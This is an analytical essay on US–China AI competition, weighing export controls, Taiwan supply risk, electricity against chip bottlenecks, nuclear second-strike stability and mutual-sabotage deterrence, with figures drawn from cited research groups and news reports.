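Anthropic's argument that a compute advantage compounds holds only if the advantage lasts. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued that tighter controls would only speed China's move to self-reliance, while continued sales would keep it dependent. Nvidia profits from those sales, but his argument has some merit. Controls push Chinese developers onto Huawei's chips, and Huawei uses the problems they find to improve its software, much as Nvidia did with its own.

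For now, though, Huawei is limited more by chip supply than by demand. Extra demand won't increase its output much until China has better chipmaking machines and more memory, which other American controls make harder to get. Beijing's refusal of the H20 also suggests that it would pursue self-sufficiency even if Washington allowed more chip sales.

Rhodium Group compares two American policies. Under one, the US government lets Chinese companies rent compute through large American cloud providers. Under the other, it strictly enforces restrictions on renting compute and on smuggling, and withdraws the H200 licenses. The table shows compute installed in the United States as a multiple of all compute available to Chinese companies.

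| American policy | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese chip growth | 2030, strong Chinese chip growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental through American providers | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Suppose Huang is right that strict enforcement leads to strong growth in Chinese chipmaking and continued access leads to weak growth. The multiple in 2030 would be five under either policy, but strict enforcement would still have given the United States a much larger advantage in 2027 than continued access would. That could decide a fast intelligence explosion, but a slower industrial contest would continue long after the benefit had gone.

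### Can better algorithms replace chips?

Better algorithms have already made up for much of China's chip shortage. If algorithms become four times as efficient each year, as Amodei guessed, a country with a seventh of the compute could match a given model about 17 months later without getting more chips. Chinese companies have usually taken less than half that time. Public research and distillation helped them. It also helped that American companies divide their country's compute among several competing projects.

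But the leader can use the same algorithms on more chips. McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly said that access to compute is its biggest constraint.

A shortage of chips would matter most once AI did the research. In the earlier example, two countries start six months apart and their software has to double six times. With a seventh of the leader's compute, the second country would finish 42 months after the leader if research output rises in proportion to the number of AI researchers (λ = 1). If extra researchers help much less (λ = 0.5), it would finish 16 months after the leader.

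### Dependence on Taiwan

American AI companies depend on Taiwan, which China claims. Nvidia's newest computing platform relies on 150 suppliers there, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and OpenAI's first chip comes from the Taiwanese company TSMC. President Trump has said he expects the United States to have half of chip manufacturing by 2029, but shortages of labor and water could delay new American factories. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of global output (Insurance Journal, 2026).

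Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. It used input-output tables to trace which industries would suffer if chip supplies from Taiwan stopped or the two economies decoupled. The estimate covers damage to the whole economy. The United States may be more exposed in AI specifically, because SMIC makes Huawei's processors in China while Nvidia depends on TSMC.

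A Taiwan crisis that cut off chip supply would stop most new American chips but leave the existing ones running. Based on the shares Epoch AI gives, the United States had about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and China had about two million. If American supply had stopped then, China would have needed 12 years to catch up by adding one million a year, or about a year at the pace Epoch AI considers possible for Huawei by 2030. A crisis would therefore threaten the American lead much more after China had expanded its own production.

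RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* concludes from an exercise with American officials and companies that the country best able to withstand a supply disruption would have the advantage. The participants found no good short-term options for the United States.

China can also retaliate without acting against Taiwan. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*, reports that more than 5% of the equipment and materials supplied to American chipmakers comes from China, which also has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make chips. Rhodium Group expects worries about retaliation to help keep the US government from fully committing to strict controls.

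## Electricity supply by country

China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States, according to *China’s electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026). However, Huawei's AI chips for 2026 have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's. Whether China's electricity supply makes up for its shortage of chips depends on whether each country runs out of chips or electricity first.

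### The electron gap

The best-known argument that electricity supply could decide the contest over AI comes from a letter that OpenAI's chief global affairs officer sent to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser (Lehane, 2025). China added 429 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States added 51 GW. Lehane called this difference an "electron gap" and asked for a national target of 100 GW of new capacity a year, along with tax credits, loans and faster permits. OpenAI would benefit from all of these because it needs a great deal of electricity.

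China added 543 GW of generating capacity in 2025. Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk* (2026) reports that China has added more capacity since 2021 than the United States has in its whole history. The research company BloombergNEF expects China to add another 3,400 GW over five years, almost six times the American figure. But the Chinese government plans to add only 1,500 GW from 2026 to 2030, a slower pace than in 2025.

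Goldman Sachs expects China's spare capacity in 2030 to exceed three times the electricity demand of all the world's data centers. Rui Ma, who runs the media company Tech Buzz China, toured the country's AI hubs in 2025 and wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2025) that people there considered energy a "solved problem". Elon Musk predicted in January 2026 that companies would soon make more chips than they could turn on, "except for China".

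*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* (2025), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls electricity the tightest limit on American computing capacity. It reports that the largest cloud companies could not get enough power to run the chips they already had. Data center developers care most about how soon a site can get electricity. In northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, the wait can be seven years.

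### Nameplate capacity and delivered energy

The figures in the electron gap are for *nameplate capacity*, the most power a plant can produce at one moment. A solar farm comes close to that maximum around noon on a clear day and produces nothing at night. The energy a plant delivers in a year is its nameplate capacity multiplied by the hours in the year and by its capacity factor, which is its average output as a share of the maximum.

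Based on the figures in PVTIME's *315GW+119GW*, solar and wind made up 80% of China's new capacity in 2025. The table uses typical Chinese capacity factors for both.

| Source | New capacity in 2025 | Capacity factor | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 315 GW | 13% | 41 GW |
| Wind | 119 GW | 23% | 27 GW |
| Coal, gas, nuclear and hydro | 109 GW | 47% | 51 GW |
| Total | 543 GW | 22% | about 120 GW |

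These factors fit the national statistics. According to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026), wind and solar made up 47.3% of China's generating capacity but produced 22% of its electricity.

An average of 120 GW comes to about 1,050 terawatt-hours a year. China's consumption rose by less than half of that in 2025, growing 5% to 10,368 terawatt-hours, according to S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026). That increase equals about 56 GW running constantly. Many of the new plants opened too late in the year to contribute much, and others replaced output from older plants. Xinhua's *Solar leads growth in China's power generation capacity* (2026) gives an average of 3,119 hours of full output per plant, 312 fewer than in 2024. Some of that drop comes from the growing share of solar, but some comes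 from coal plants that could produce more if data centers needed it.

The American figure also shrinks when capacity is converted to average output. Of the capacity the United States added in 2024, about 30 GW was solar, 5 GW was wind, and much of the rest was batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it. The new capacity's average output was probably around 10 GW. China added 429 GW that year, 83% of it wind and solar according to the Delaware Valley Journal, and that capacity would average about 90 GW. China's additions would therefore still produce eight or nine times as much electricity as the American ones.

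Data centers also need power when everybody else does, such as on a winter evening, so grid planners count only the share of a plant's capacity they can rely on when supply is tightest. For PJM, the largest American grid, CSIS lists this share as 95% for nuclear, 84% for coal, 78% for gas, 34% for onshore wind and 13% for solar. By this measure, American capacity has hardly grown since 2010, although nameplate capacity rose by 172 GW.

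Lehane's target of 100 GW a year is a poor guide to what data centers need. American companies planned to add 86 GW in 2026, according to Live in the Future's *America Is Adding 86 Gigawatts of Power This Year* (2026), which is already close to the target. But *US Grid Constraints*, a SemiAnalysis study (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas et al., 2026), forecasts that the country will gain only about 15 GW a year of capacity that grid operators can rely on. If the percentages PJM uses to estimate reliable capacity applied in China, the country's 2025 additions would provide very roughly 170 GW of it.

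### How much of it AI uses

Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW. It multiplied each chip's maximum power by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other equipment. Actual use was lower, because companies had not yet installed all the chips and few chips run at their maximum all the time. The power plants China built in 2025 alone could supply four times the estimated 30 GW.

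China's own AI chips, roughly two million H100-equivalents, would use about 4 GW at two kilowatts each, or a third of one percent of the country's average electricity consumption. If the United States has 72% of the world's AI compute, its chips need up to 22 GW. That is about 4% of American generation, which averages 510 GW based on figures in EIA's *Wind and solar generated a record 17% of U.S. electricity in 2025* (2026).

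Four percent is manageable, but the growth in demand is harder to supply. American electricity demand barely changed for two decades, so utilities and equipment makers got used to building little. BloombergNEF expects data centers to account for 38% of the growth in American demand between 2024 and 2030, but only 6% of the growth in China, where factories and electric cars add far more. Forecasts for AI have also kept rising. In July 2025, Anthropic expected the American AI sector to need at least 50 GW by 2028. A year later, *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) said that American AI data centers could need 100 GW by 2030 if the trend continued.

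### Why builders can pay for power

In December 2025, Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI argued in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. According to Ostrovsky, this is mainly because electricity costs little compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can probably pay whatever it takes to power them.

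Cheap electricity in China's inland provinces is only a small advantage, because power costs little compared with building a data center. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia cost about $6.4 billion, and its computing equipment draws 170 megawatts. Running constantly, the equipment would use about 1.5 terawatt-hours a year, which would cost $75 million at five cents per kilowatt-hour or $150 million at ten cents. Over five years, the higher price would add about $370 million, or 6% of the construction cost.

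Getting power early is worth much more than getting it cheaply. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, estimated that each quarter's delay to a one-gigawatt data center costs about $10 billion in revenue, according to 刘 (2026), in *综述丨美国人工智能建设遭遇电力瓶颈* ("US AI construction hits a power bottleneck"). Huang had a commercial interest in faster construction because Nvidia sells the chips. Goldman Sachs has a lower figure, calculating that a gigawatt must earn about $2.9 billion a quarter ($11.6 billion a year) to give cloud companies a 15% return. Paying an extra ten cents per kilowatt-hour would cost about $220 million a quarter, far less than either figure, so a builder should accept very expensive power if the alternative is to wait.

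Companies can avoid waiting by using *behind-the-meter* power, which they generate at the data center itself, usually from natural gas. Musk's xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days. Morgan Stanley values the American market for such equipment at about $240 billion for 120 GW, or $2 billion per gigawatt, according to 金融界's *大摩：美国AI供电缺口或达77GW 有望催生2400亿美元市场* (2026) ("Morgan Stanley: US AI power gap may reach 77 GW"). OpenAI's 1.2 GW Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will cost well over $40 billion, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026), so a private power plant of the same size would add only about 6% to the cost.

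A site could also run entirely on solar power and batteries, but it would need a great deal of equipment. If solar panels averaged a quarter of their maximum output, supplying 1 GW around the clock would take 4 GW of panels. Batteries would have to cover about 14 hours a day, while most grid batteries can supply power for only a few hours. The site would still need another source during long cloudy spells, so solar is more useful for reducing gas use than for replacing gas entirely.

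Data centers could instead use less power when the grid is under strain. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that cutting their annual consumption by 0.25% at the right times, equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours a year, would free 76 GW of existing grid capacity. The estimate is plausible because grids are built for a few hours of extreme demand, and much of their equipment sits idle the rest of the time. But the grid operator has to trust that a data center will cut its use when asked, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect commercial and regulatory obstacles to slow adoption.

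Spending more does not immediately increase the supply of turbines, transformers or electricians. A company that outbids other buyers gets its power sooner, but at first this makes another buyer wait longer. High prices increase the total supply only after manufacturers expand their factories.

### Turbines, queues and private power plants

Events in 2026 support parts of both arguments. Utilities now wait three to four years for a large gas turbine or the transformer to connect it, about twice as long as before. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues therefore expect less than 10 GW of new gas capacity on the American grid in each of 2026 and 2027, and they calculate that the grid will have no reliable capacity to spare for new data centers by 2027. In an auction of capacity for 2027 and 2028, PJM already secured a reserve of only 14.4% against a target of 20%, a shortfall of about 6.5 GW.

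Works in Progress argues that the United States has enough electricity and that the problem is connecting to the grid. The median power plant waited 55 months for a grid connection in 2023, up from less than 20 months in 2005. Grid operators take requests in order and charge little for them, so developers apply for projects they may never build, often in several places at once. They have withdrawn 72% of the connection requests submitted since 2000. In October 2025, data center requests to the main Texas grid totaled 143.5 GW, although the grid's record demand from all customers was 85.9 GW. Many of those data centers will never exist, which is a reason to distrust forecasts based on requests.

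Yew and Wen quote the data scientist Wen Yonggang as saying that the United States doesn't make enough transformers and relies on imports, including some from China. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* reports waits of four to five years for transformers and calls China the world's largest producer of the equipment that connects data centers to the grid. China could therefore slow American construction by restricting exports of this equipment, much as the United States restricts chip exports.

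Builders have worked around the shortage faster than many expected. They buy fuel cells and smaller gas engines from companies with shorter waiting lists, and some convert engines from retired aircraft into generators. They also accept less reliable power. Meta aims for many of its new AI data centers to run only 99% of the time, without backup generators. This makes a private power plant much cheaper. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect behind-the-meter plants to power well over half of new American data centers from 2028.

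Morgan Stanley still expects American data centers, which it estimates will need 97 GW by 2028, to fall short by 70 GW, or by 33 GW with on-site plants and other special arrangements. EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Projects 32-Gigawatt U.S. Data Center Power Gap by 2028* (2026) puts the gap at 32 GW, about 34% of what developers need. 李's *ASIC、存储和光模块等组件的“尾部风险* (an article on the risk to suppliers of other components) adds that the forecast includes 19 GW from on-site gas turbines and engines and 6 GW from fuel cells. A shortage of skilled labor may limit further additions, since CSIS estimates that the present workforce can install only 10 to 20 GW of gas capacity a year.

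This shortfall is measured against developers' plans, which are very ambitious. If a third of the 97 GW never got power, the remaining 64 GW would still be twice what all the world's AI chips needed at the end of 2025. Power will therefore probably slow American growth considerably but not stop it. This supports Epoch AI's view that the United States can keep expanding, but Musk and CSIS are right that a company can have chips without the power to run them.

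### Delayed and completed projects

Project Lighthouse in Port Washington, Wisconsin, shows how a single permit can delay a frontier site. Oracle planned to deliver the 1.3-gigawatt data center, part of OpenAI's Stargate program, in the second half of 2027. The site depends on a new high-voltage line, which local landowners organized to oppose. Tomich (2026) reported in *Wisconsin tells $1.4B data center power line to start over* that in August 2026 the state's Public Service Commission revoked its earlier finding that the application was complete.

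The transmission company had added or replaced 564 documents since that finding, according to 张 in *美国反对浪潮加剧！甲骨文又一巨型数据中心或因“通不了电”搁浅* ("Another giant Oracle data center may stall for lack of power"). The research firm Aterio now expects the data center to have full power in October 2028, or April 2029 if the commission takes its usual time. The estimated cost of the line has risen by about 75%. *Why Oracle’s 1.3GW Project Lighthouse may not see full power until 2029* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the site may get 310 megawatts in late 2027, about a quarter of what it needs.

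Data centers with on-site power still face local opposition. In New Mexico, regulators blocked a permit for a gas pipeline to another large Oracle data center, and in September Oracle warned the developer that it would delay payments if the site was not ready in 2028. In Memphis, researchers found that nitrogen dioxide, which can worsen lung disease, rose sharply near xAI's data center after the company installed gas turbines. Higher bills also cause anger. Ostrovsky cites an independent monitor's finding that wholesale electricity prices rose 76% in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest and that data centers caused up to a quarter of the increase, though other analysts blame poor forecasts by the grid operator.

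NYU DRI reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of data center capacity planned for 2026 faced delays or cancellation. But Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, who track construction building by building, expected the country to add 21 GW that year and thought reports of delays were often exaggerated. The two totals evidently cover different sets of projects.

Completed sites are better evidence than plans. Epoch AI found that the record for computing-equipment power at a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. In April 2026, the Stargate site in Abilene had 0.3 GW running, and six other American sites were under construction. In November, Morgan Stanley estimated that about 5 GW of American capacity could open in 2029, a year later than planned, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026). That is only about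 5% of the demand it forecast for 2028.

Such delays have a small effect nationally but could hurt a single company much more. If OpenAI needed a particular site to train its next model, a year's delay there would set it back by more than the American lead over China. Other American companies with power elsewhere would probably keep the country ahead.

### Training at several sites at once

A company that cannot get enough power at one site can spread its computing across several. Epoch AI estimated that AI power demand was split about equally between training, experiments and running finished models. Companies can easily run finished models at many sites, because each request needs only a few chips. Most experiments are also small enough to fit in one ordinary data center.

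The largest training runs are harder to divide. The Electric Power Research Institute estimates that a single run could need 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030, according to S&P Global. The largest American power plant has a capacity of about 7 GW, so the biggest runs could need more power than any one American plant can supply.

To train one model at several sites, a company puts a copy of the model at each. Every site processes different data and calculates how its copy's internal numbers should change. The sites exchange and combine these changes, then continue from the same updated model. They must do this many thousands of times.

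The connection between sites has to be fast enough that the chips rarely wait for data. If a model has five trillion parameters and the change to each takes two bytes, a full set of changes is ten terabytes, which takes eight seconds to send at ten terabits per second. Sites that compute for a minute between exchanges lose little time, and they can send one set of changes while computing the next. Distance matters much less, since a signal crosses 2,000 kilometers of optical fiber in about a hundredth of a second.

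In a 2025 report, Epoch AI described how a company could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over about a dozen sites across thousands of kilometers. Epoch AI thought developers would probably build data centers of several gigawatts before resorting to this. Distributed training would help the United States use many small pockets of spare power. China could use the same method to combine scattered data centers, but it would still need chips for them.

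### Whether power can replace chips

A country's usable compute is the smaller of two quantities:

usable compute = the smaller of (chips) and (power ÷ power per chip)

The Horinger data center in China has Chinese chips equivalent to about 81,000 H100s on 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. This figure excludes cooling, which might add a quarter. A later building at the site, which Epoch AI expects to open in February 2028, will use Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips, and the projections for it imply about 3.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

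According to Epoch AI's figures, the world's AI chips, equivalent to about 20 million H100s, need 30 GW including cooling, or 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by about 40% a year. If Nvidia's 2026 chips are a year ahead of that average, they need about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, and chips from 2028 would need about 0.55. The table applies these rates to the two companies' output.

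| Chips | H100-equivalents | Kilowatts each | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, 2026 | 880,000 | 2.1 | 1.8 GW |
| Huawei, 2026, at the Ascend 950 rate | 880,000 | 3.6 | 3.2 GW |
| Nvidia, 2026 | 23 million | 1.1 | 25 GW |
| Nvidia, 2028 | 100 million | 0.55 | 55 GW |
| Huawei, 2030, optimistic case | 12 to 18 million | 2.1 to 3.6 | 25 to 65 GW |

At its 2025 pace, China takes less than a week to add enough generating capacity to run all the chips Huawei makes in a year, or about ten days at the higher rate. Doubling China's electricity supply would hardly change its usable compute, while doubling its chip supply would eventually double it. The buildings at Horinger are consistent with this, since Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of their racks are empty, based on a reported occupancy rate for the area.

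The United States is in nearly the opposite position. If 60% of Nvidia's 2026 chips stayed in the country, they would need about 15 GW. That is as much reliable capacity as the American grid adds in a year, and factories, homes and other companies' AI chips also need some of it. Where chips are unused for lack of power, one more gigawatt would power about 900,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than Huawei makes in a year.

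CNAS found in 2026 that chips are scarce in the United States too. A country can be short of both chips and power, because companies order chips to match the sites they expect to have, and one company may lack chips while another lacks power. But American executives talk about electricity and Chinese executives about chips because each group is describing its own shortage. Neither shortage shows which country has more compute.

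Abundant power lets China use chips that would be unattractive in the United States. An American company with a fixed amount of power would lose more than half of its computing capacity if it replaced new Nvidia chips with Huawei's. A Chinese company loses nothing by using inefficient chips, because the power would otherwise go unused.

### What would make electricity decisive

Chinese chip production would have to grow enormously before electricity supply mattered, and Huawei is unlikely to make enough chips for that before about 2029. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, each year's new Huawei chips would need 25 to 65 GW. China's total electricity consumption grew by about 56 GW in 2025, so a country without China's ability to build power plants would struggle to run that many inefficient chips.

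Imported chips could bring the date forward to almost any time. Three million H200s from Nvidia would need about 4.5 GW at the average rate for AI chips, which China could easily supply. EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Forecasts 316 GW of Worldwide Data Center IT Capacity* (2026) reports that the capacity of the world's data centers is expected to grow by 180 GW between the end of 2026 and 2030. China could power all the added computing equipment with about a year and a half of construction at its 2025 pace, if nothing else in the country needed the new electricity.

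An American power shortage would also make chip sales to China more tempting. If Nvidia's customers could not power all the chips they had ordered, the company would look for buyers with spare electricity and have a stronger argument against export controls. China could then quickly turn its electricity into compute. Washington can prevent this if it is willing to let some chips go unsold or send them to friendly countries.

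Some data centers are already likely to go abroad. Morgan Stanley has cut its forecast of the American share of world compute from 60% to 55%. But slow permits in Europe and the risk of conflict in the Middle East limit how much can move. A bloc led by the United States could therefore keep its lead in compute while relying more on the electricity of America's partners, but the United States would then depend more on those partners in a crisis.

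China's electricity supply could decide the contest without imported chips only if the American power shortage became far worse than anyone forecasts. If Huawei produced 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, the United States would need only about 3 to 5 GW of new power that year to add as much compute, assuming American chips continue to become 40% more efficient each year. If their efficiency stopped improving after 2026, the country would need 13 to 20 GW. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the American grid to gain more than 20 GW of reliable capacity a year by the end of the decade, not counting private power plants.

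The American power shortage is likely to be worst in 2027 and 2028, after the grid has used up its spare capacity and before many of the new gas plants open. If an intelligence explosion began in those years, the power American data centers already have would still support several times China's compute. A longer contest that extended to factories and robots would favor China more.

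## Military analyses, war games and scenarios

A state with the best AI and the largest economy could still lose its cities to a weaker rival's nuclear weapons. The hardest test for a decisive strategic advantage is therefore a rival's *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack. Horowitz (2026) expects AI's effect on stability between nuclear powers to depend fundamentally on second-strike capability.

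AI could make a state much richer and its army much stronger, but the state still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. The political scientist James Fearon explains why in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He compares wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which depend on size, strength and skill. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake, and few governments care about anything more than their own survival.

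To escape this limit, a state would have to prevent its rival from retaliating. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy discussed three ways to do this in a podcast interview that 80,000 Hours released in March 2026. The attacker could destroy all of its rival's weapons before they were launched, intercept the missiles that survived, or block the launch order.

### Submarines and mobile launchers

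Nuclear powers protect their weapons by hardening and concealing them, as the forum essay *AI and ISR* explains. They bury some missiles in reinforced silos and hide others on submarines and trucks. AI threatens concealment more than hardening. Fetter and Sankaran (2024) warn in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that a combination of new technologies could let a state continuously track submarines, mobile launchers and bombers.

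Submarines are the hardest to find. The search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and seawater blocks radar. Low-frequency sound travels far, but modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI might combine faint clues that people would miss, such as sonar echoes, small disturbances in the magnetic field and satellite images of wakes. Winter-Levy doubts that this would be enough, because covering the oceans would take an enormous number of underwater drones and sensors, some in waters where the other side could sabotage them.

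The defender can also jam sensors, play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or keep its submarines close to home. Fearon passes on a suggestion that countries could put them in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, beyond the reach of enemy submarine hunters. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years.

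From the 1960s to the 1980s, however, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. According to Winter-Levy, the Soviet Union was somewhat slow to adapt, but the US never tracked enough of its submarines to be able to disarm it.

Truck-mounted launchers, which Russia and China use, are a more promising target for AI. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review, and AI is good at this kind of sorting. But the defender has many cheap countermeasures, such as hanging nets over roads, building decoys, and moving launchers at night or under cloud.

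The defender can also drive its launchers faster. If analysts last located a launcher half an hour ago and it travels at 30 kilometers an hour, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 700 square kilometers. At 60 kilometers an hour, the area is four times as large. Roads and terrain narrow the search in both cases, but the extra speed still makes the launcher much harder to find, and the defender does not need AI as good as the attacker's to achieve this.

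### Missile defense and command systems

A missile fired between the United States and Russia or China takes about half an hour to arrive and travels through space at around 20 times the speed of sound. The defender has to detect it, predict its path, tell it apart from decoys and hit it. AI could help with most of these steps, but it would need reliable data on what enemy decoys look like, and the enemy could spoil that data by disguising its missile tests. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

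Even a perfect missile defense would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to travel thousands of miles. Fearon adds that a state could smuggle small bombs into a rival's territory in advance, as people already smuggle drugs.

Cyberattacks on command systems are harder to assess. A lead in AI models would matter most directly in such attacks, given the hacking ability of models such as Claude Mythos Preview. An attacker might shut down early-warning systems or block orders. Fearon thinks the damage would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the systems recovered. He recommends isolating these systems more rigorously from outside networks and protecting radio orders with codes that exist only on paper.

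Some governments have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that would trigger retaliation if it detected signs that the country's leadership was gone.

### How certain an attacker would need to be

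A disarming attack must destroy every target at once on the first try, and the attacker cannot rehearse it on the real targets. Suppose a rival has 100 separate launchers, silos and submarines, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each. If these chances are independent, the attacker has only a 37% chance of destroying all of them. At 99.9% each, there is still about a one in ten chance that something survives, and a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

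Experts disagree about whether a first strike must destroy all of the enemy's nuclear weapons to be useful. Most academics think that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10% could still devastate the United States. American policy has long favored *damage limitation*, which treats losing two cities as very different from losing 20. On that view, AI could help a state in a nuclear crisis even if it didn't make a perfect first strike possible. A threat to escalate would be more credible if both sides believed that the attacker would lose fewer cities. That could improve the attacker's bargaining position, but a state that still expects to lose cities does not have complete world domination.

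A very fast takeoff would weaken some of these objections. Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether a state can turn AI into military advantage faster than others can adapt. A sudden improvement in analyzing intelligence that a state already collects would be especially dangerous, because rivals might not notice it. Filling the ocean with sensors or launching a huge missile defense would be easy to see, giving rivals time to respond. A lead of months is therefore most threatening when a state can exploit it using only software and existing chips.

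Its leaders would still have to trust an untested system enough to start a nuclear war. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, another forum essay, similarly concludes that a disarming strike could succeed with a large technological lead, but that success would not be certain enough to justify the risk.

Fearon tries to extend his argument to superintelligence. He objects that there is no way to plan against a superintelligence if people may credit it with any ability that physics allows, so he looks for limits. For example, AI cannot predict which route a general will choose if the general decides by tossing coins in private. He admits he has no answer to an AI that can brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be anyone's main worry. His case is strong against better sensors, missiles and hacking tools, but much weaker against abilities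 that nobody can yet describe.

### Cheaper weapons and the cost of defense

By contrast, Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that cost has always been a bigger obstacle to a disarming strike than physics. By the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. The leading state could then afford a dense network of radar and laser satellites to look for submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

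The argument depends on the *cost-exchange ratio*, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of stopping it. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so a state that relies on interceptors loses any spending contest. If interceptors cost only $100,000, that state could build them faster than its rival built missiles, but this would require a hundredfold drop in price. The tenfold drop Pimpale forecasts would only make the two weapons cost the same, and decoys would still cost less than either.

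Pimpale's evidence for a tenfold drop in costs is also incomplete. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and development accounts for 28 to 48% of spending and administration for 21 to 22%. If AI made both free, costs would fall only to between a third and a half of what they are now, so production would have to become much cheaper too. Pimpale argues that suppliers' prices also largely reflect the cost of mental work. A device that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Large savings are therefore plausible for some components, but he does not show that they would make a whole weapon ten times cheaper.

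Even if Pimpale is right about costs, a six-month lead would not be enough, because satellites and interceptors take years to build. A rival would get the same cheap engineering six months later and could use it to build decoys, new submarines and missiles. Pimpale's scenario requires a large lead that lasts for years, or one that grows faster than the rival can respond. It also requires factories and energy for the hardware, which would give the country with more industry a better chance of keeping up.

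### How quickly armed forces can use AI

The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, calls a lead of a few months "effectively meaningless from a military standpoint" because armed forces take years to absorb AI. But in its *2028* paper, Anthropic expects states to field new capabilities in weeks. Both can be right about different uses, since new software can reach the field much sooner than new hardware.

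The Cipher Brief's account of the Pentagon gives reasons to doubt that the military will typically deploy new AI within weeks. Most military AI needs an internet connection, which an enemy would try to cut. OpenAI's contract gives the Pentagon access to its models only through the cloud, so nobody can build them into weapons or sensors. Aaron Estes, a former defense and intelligence official, says most programs produce a working prototype but stall before it becomes a system that troops can trust.

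A country's best AI company may not work with its armed forces. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified American networks. After it refused to drop its restrictions on using them for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The United States can therefore lead in AI while its military loses access to one of the leading models. According to The Cipher Brief, China can direct its technology companies into military work more easily than the United States can, and outsiders know little about the Chinese models that companies have not released.

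Slow procurement hurts defenders as well. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) notes that construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and is expected to finish in 2031. Even modest changes to nuclear warheads usually take a decade. If AI found a weakness in one of these systems, the United States might be unable to fix it in time. Generous and his colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory recommend preparing many different ways to retaliate, though they warn that this could start an arms race.

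They also explain why computing power could matter more than expert staff in the search for such weaknesses. Paying a small team of mathematicians to explore one unlikely idea for breaking a code might cost a million dollars. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. They think that where answers are easy to check, the advantage may go to the state with the most "abundant, energy-efficient compute". Efficient chips would help as much as additional electricity.

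### Why a rival might use sabotage

A government that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to act while it still can. In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, predicted that states would sabotage any rival close to dominance in AI. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

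A state that builds superintelligence will either control it and gain power over everyone else, or lose control of it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* explains that both outcomes endanger the state's rivals, so they would threaten to disrupt the project or actually disrupt it. If the leading state believes these threats, it may not try for dominance. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* argues that the same reasoning applies to Russia as well as China, since Vladimir Putin has little chance of getting the technology first.

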